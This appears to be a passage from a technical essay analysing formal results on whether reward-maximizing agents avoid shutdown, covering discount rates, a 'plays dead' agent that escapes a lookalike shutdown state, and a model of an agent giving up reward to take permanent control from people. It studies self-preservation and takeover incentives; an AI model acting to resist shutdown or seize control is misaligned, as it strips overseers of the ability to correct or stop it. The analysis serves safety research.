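Without that last condition, an arbitrarily small change can ruin the result. In the counterexample, the agent "plays dead". Every route to shutdown is redirected to a lookalike state, where one action earns a tiny reward and has a small chance δ of letting the agent out. If δ is 0.001, the agent stays there for about 1,000 steps on average before it escapes. Making δ smaller brings the lookalike closer to real shutdown, but the agent still never shuts down. The name overstates the agent's cunning, because although the agent does keep trying to get out, no policy could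 reach the real "off" state once every route was redirected.

Another result covers a fixed policy, such as a language model, and doesn't require a reward function. It locates states by the model's internal representation of its input, so that similar inputs are usually close together. A tiny change can suddenly raise the probability that the model shuts down, but can't suddenly lower it. For small enough changes, the probability falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

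(number of safe states) × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

Here λ describes how slowly the model leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown, and a value near 1 means very slowly. With one safe state, the multiplier is 110 if λ is 0.9 and 10,100 if λ is 0.99. A change of size 0.0001 could lower the probability by at most about one percentage point in the first case. In the second case, the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit how far the probability could fall.

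Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful in practice. Their definition of safety is also weak, since an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a long time first. Giving any agent a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step would make it "safe" with N equal to a million. They expect the guarantee for language models to become less useful as models improve, because models that better distinguish tests from real use will represent the two as farther apart.

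## How far ahead the system has to look

An agent can usually shut down at once, while the alternatives may take time to reach. A power-seeking theorem therefore has to specify how much a delay lowers an outcome's value to the agent. Robust-convergence definitions include no such penalty, because they don't limit how long a system can take to reach its target.

### Why the shutdown result uses average reward

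The general result about shutdown, Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues, applies to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. Its proof swaps the reward for being off with the reward for another state where the agent can stay. This turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, but only if the delay in reaching the other state doesn't lower the agent's return.

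Suppose being off is worth x per step, and another state is worth y per step but takes k steps longer to reach. An agent with discount rate γ compares x with γᵏy, or y with γᵏx after the two rewards are swapped. If γ is 0.9 and k is 5, γᵏ is about 0.59. With x = 1 and y = 0.8, the agent shuts down both before the swap (1 > 0.47) and after it (0.8 > 0.59). The same happens whenever the smaller reward is more than 59% of the larger one. If only the long-run average counts, a finite delay has no effect, so swapping unequal rewards always reverses the agent's choice.

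Proposition 6.9 does hold at every discount rate, but it needs options whose timing matches exactly. Thorstad leaves out the corollary to keep the mathematics manageable, and uses the proposition to conclude that in the eight-state world, going left beats or ties with shutdown for most reward functions at any discount rate. This is wrong, as we can see from the eight goals that are worth 0 in one state and 1 everywhere else:

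- If "off" is worth 0, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't.
- If the left entrance or L1 is worth 0, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't.
- In the other five cases, both are optimal.

At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for twice as many reward functions in this orbit as avoiding shutdown is. The mistake overstates what the theorems prove, so it doesn't weaken Thorstad's objections.

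### Five more steps

A small invented world shows how much discounting can matter. An agent can enter a terminal state now, or travel for five more steps without reward and then choose among three states where it can stay forever. The rewards for these four states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let x be the terminal state's reward and M the highest of the other three rewards. The long route is better if γ⁵M is greater than x. Since x is uniform, the chance of this for a given M is γ⁵M. M averages 3/4, so the long route is optimal with probability γ⁵ × 3/4.

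We can also compare the POWER of the terminal state, which is always 1/2, with the POWER of the first state on the long route, which is γ⁴ × 3/4. This has one fewer factor of γ because POWER doesn't discount the first step after the present state.

| γ | Chance that the long route is optimal | POWER after setting out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.49 |
| 0.91 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 71% | 0.72 |
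| limit as γ approaches 1 | 75% | 0.75 |

The long route becomes the majority choice only when γ is above about 0.922. Adding more lasting states lowers this threshold only slightly. With n lasting states, the probability of choosing the long route is γ⁵ × n/(n + 1), which is always less than γ⁵. So when γ is below about 0.871, the agent usually shuts down however many lasting states there are.

Distance matters more. If the route took 50 extra steps instead of five, γ would have to be above 0.992, and for 500 steps, above 0.9992. No discount rate below 1 is far-sighted in every environment. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on what counts as a step. If each step lasts a second, an agent with γ = 0.99 values a reward ten minutes away at only about 0.24% of the same reward now.

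These figures also depend on the goals. If only one of the four final states has any reward, the agent goes there at any γ above 0, because a heavily discounted reward is still better than nothing. Under three of these four goals, the agent takes the long route even at γ = 0.5. Impatience makes shutdown more attractive when shutdown is a reasonably good substitute for the final states farther away.

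### What carries over to discount rates near 1

In the five-step world, setting out leads to more POWER than shutting down at γ = 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, this is also true at values slightly below 1, in this case down to about 0.904. We can't derive that number from continuity alone, or determine which action is optimal more often. Between 0.904 and 0.922, setting out leads to more POWER, but shutting down is optimal more often.

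For a single goal, maximizing average reward can be reduced to maximizing discounted reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite MDP with a given reward function has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor. For any discount factor above this threshold, every policy that maximizes discounted reward is also Blackwell optimal, meaning it remains optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy also maximizes average reward.

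The threshold can be very close to 1, though, and no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for all goals. Suppose the four final rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in some order. At γ = 0.9, all 24 orders favour shutdown, because even a reward of 1 at the end of the long route is worth only 0.59. Above about 0.979, 18 of the 24 favour the long route, as they would under average reward. If the four rewards were all within 1% of one another, every order would favour shutdown until γ reached about 0.998.

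In some orbits, shutting down is better than setting out for most of the goals that distinguish the two, however close γ is to 1. One such orbit in the five-step world contains the goals that are worth 0 in one state and 1 in the other nine. These goals can reward the states along the route, which until now have had no reward. If one of the five states along the route is worth 0, the agent does better by shutting down, because it would miss a reward on the way. If the terminal state is worth 0, the agent does better by setting out. In the other four cases, the two are equally good. Shutting down is therefore better for five goals and setting out for one, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

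Under average reward, the five cases that favour shutdown become ties, because one missed reward doesn't change the long-run average. That leaves one case that favours setting out and none that favours shutdown, as the corollary requires. These ties are one reason optimality results for average reward don't automatically extend to discount rates just below 1. They matter less if goals are drawn from a continuous distribution, because exact ties then almost never happen.

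### When shutdown pays only once

Krakovna and Kramar also need a high discount rate, for a different reason. Shutdown gives reward only once in their model, so their swap works only if the discounted number of visits to a recurrent state is greater than 1. They list this among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed.

In the five-step world, the discounted number of visits to a lasting state is γ⁵/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.755 and is about 5.9 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the long route is optimal about 99.9% of the time if shutdown gives reward only once, but 44% of the time if it gives reward at every step. The distance is the same in both cases. A claim that agents with γ = 0.9 tend to avoid shutdown therefore depends heavily on whether the model rewards shutdown once or at every step, and a modeller could easily make that choice without much thought.

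Patience matters in much the same way when shutdown is a risk that the agent can pay to remove. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns a constant reward while it runs and nothing after shutdown. At each step, people switch it off with probability p. The agent can give up one step's reward to take control permanently, and the attempt always succeeds. If there is no other cost, taking control is better when

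γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p).

The threshold for γ is about 0.91 when the risk is 1% per step and about 0.99 when it is 0.01%, so a more patient agent would act on a smaller risk. An agent with γ = 0.99 facing a 1% risk per step would give up to about 49 steps' worth of reward to remove it.

The calculation is sound for the one goal it covers, under which running is always better than being off. But Saklakov overstates Turner and colleagues' result by citing them as proving that almost every reward function makes it optimal to avoid shutdown. They prove that, under average reward, no orbit contains more reward functions that favor shutdown than favor avoiding it. In the five-step world, shutdown is optimal for a quarter of goals in the limit.

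### Targets and deadlines

A system that is certain to reach its target takes whatever route leads there. Suppose we build four systems for the five-step world, each targeting a different one of the four final states. Three of them take the long route, and they would still take it if it were five million steps long. This three-in-four share matches the 75% for uniform rewards as γ approaches 1. Robust convergence therefore resembles average reward in ignoring delay, although we had to supply the four targets ourselves.

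An agent that maximizes average reward loses nothing by wandering for a million steps, provided it eventually settles. A robustly converging system can be just as slow. Neither standard penalizes delay, so neither gives a system a reason to resist a temporary shutdown that leaves it able to finish later.

The resemblance disappears if we add a short deadline, such as the time limit T that Flint considered. If the system has to reach its target by then, a deadline of three steps excludes the three systems that take the long route, which takes six steps from the start, and only the system that shuts down qualifies. With a deadline of six steps, all four qualify. If the system only has to be heading for its target until time T, all four qualify under either deadline, but then we need a way to tell where a system is heading before it gets there.

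A deadline affects a reward maximizer more gradually. If the agent adds up its rewards over T steps without discounting, it collects reward for T steps by shutting down and for T − 5 by taking the long route. For deadlines of at least five steps, the long route is optimal with probability (1 − 5/T) × 3/4, which is about 38% for a deadline of 10 steps, 50% for 15 and 71% for 100. The agent can reach a lasting state in six steps, but the long route is optimal more than half the time only when the deadline is longer than 15 steps.

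### Arriving and staying

Continued operation matters most when the system has to keep the world in its target state. A robot that brings a ball to the bottom of a valley can then switch off, because gravity keeps the ball there, but a robot that holds a door open against a spring has to keep running. Both cases can meet the definition of robust convergence, which requires the whole system to stay in its target set but doesn't require any particular part to keep working.

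If each step carries a 1% risk that somebody switches the robot off, a job that takes six steps succeeds about 94% of the time. A robot that has to hold the door for 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long. To do its job reliably, the second robot would need a way to prevent shutdown, recover from it, or have something else hold the door.

Average reward is better suited to goals about staying in particular states, because a reward that the agent collects only once doesn't change the average over an endless future. To represent the goal of delivering a ball once, we would have to include the delivery in the state, for example by separating "off, ball delivered" from "off, ball not delivered". If every state in which the ball is at the bottom gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0, the agent has a reason to avoid permanent shutdown until it delivers the ball,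 but not afterwards, unless the ball might move again.

### Fast, patient or able to plan

We can't infer how patient a system is from how quickly it reaches its target. In the five-step world, an agent that shuts down immediately might be impatient, or it might be very patient and value being off more than anything else. An agent that makes the whole journey needn't be patient, since it might see no value in the terminal state. The ball in thick mud takes a long time to get near the bottom, but it has no discount rate.

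Turner and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Given any reward function and any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, we can construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at any other such rate. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 values one lasting state at 1, the terminal state at 0.6 and everything else at 0, so it takes the long route. An agent with γ = 0.5 takes the same route if the lasting state is worth 50, the terminal state is worth 30 and each state along the way is worth between 47 and 49. The second agent cares little about the destination at first, but every step towards it gives more reward than shutting down. We can't tell from their routes which agent is patient, even if we know that both are optimal.

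In the discussion of *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner distinguished an agent's discount rate from the number of steps ahead it can plan. The theorems assume that the agent has found the best policy, however many steps ahead it has to look. A patient agent that could plan only three steps ahead wouldn't see the lasting states in the five-step world, and might shut down for that reason. But Turner agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent with limited foresight, because it can't yet tell which options it will need. An agent that had learned this rule could therefore be more inclined to keep its options open if it planned poorly.

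It may also be possible to make an agent work quickly without giving it a reason to keep running. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. A discount rate can make such an agent prefer to finish its task sooner within a run of a given length. But under further conditions that the paper describes as likely for advanced agents, it won't give up anything to make a longer run more likely than a shorter one, so it has no reason to make sacrifices to prevent shutdown. An observer could easily mistake its speed for a preference for staying on.
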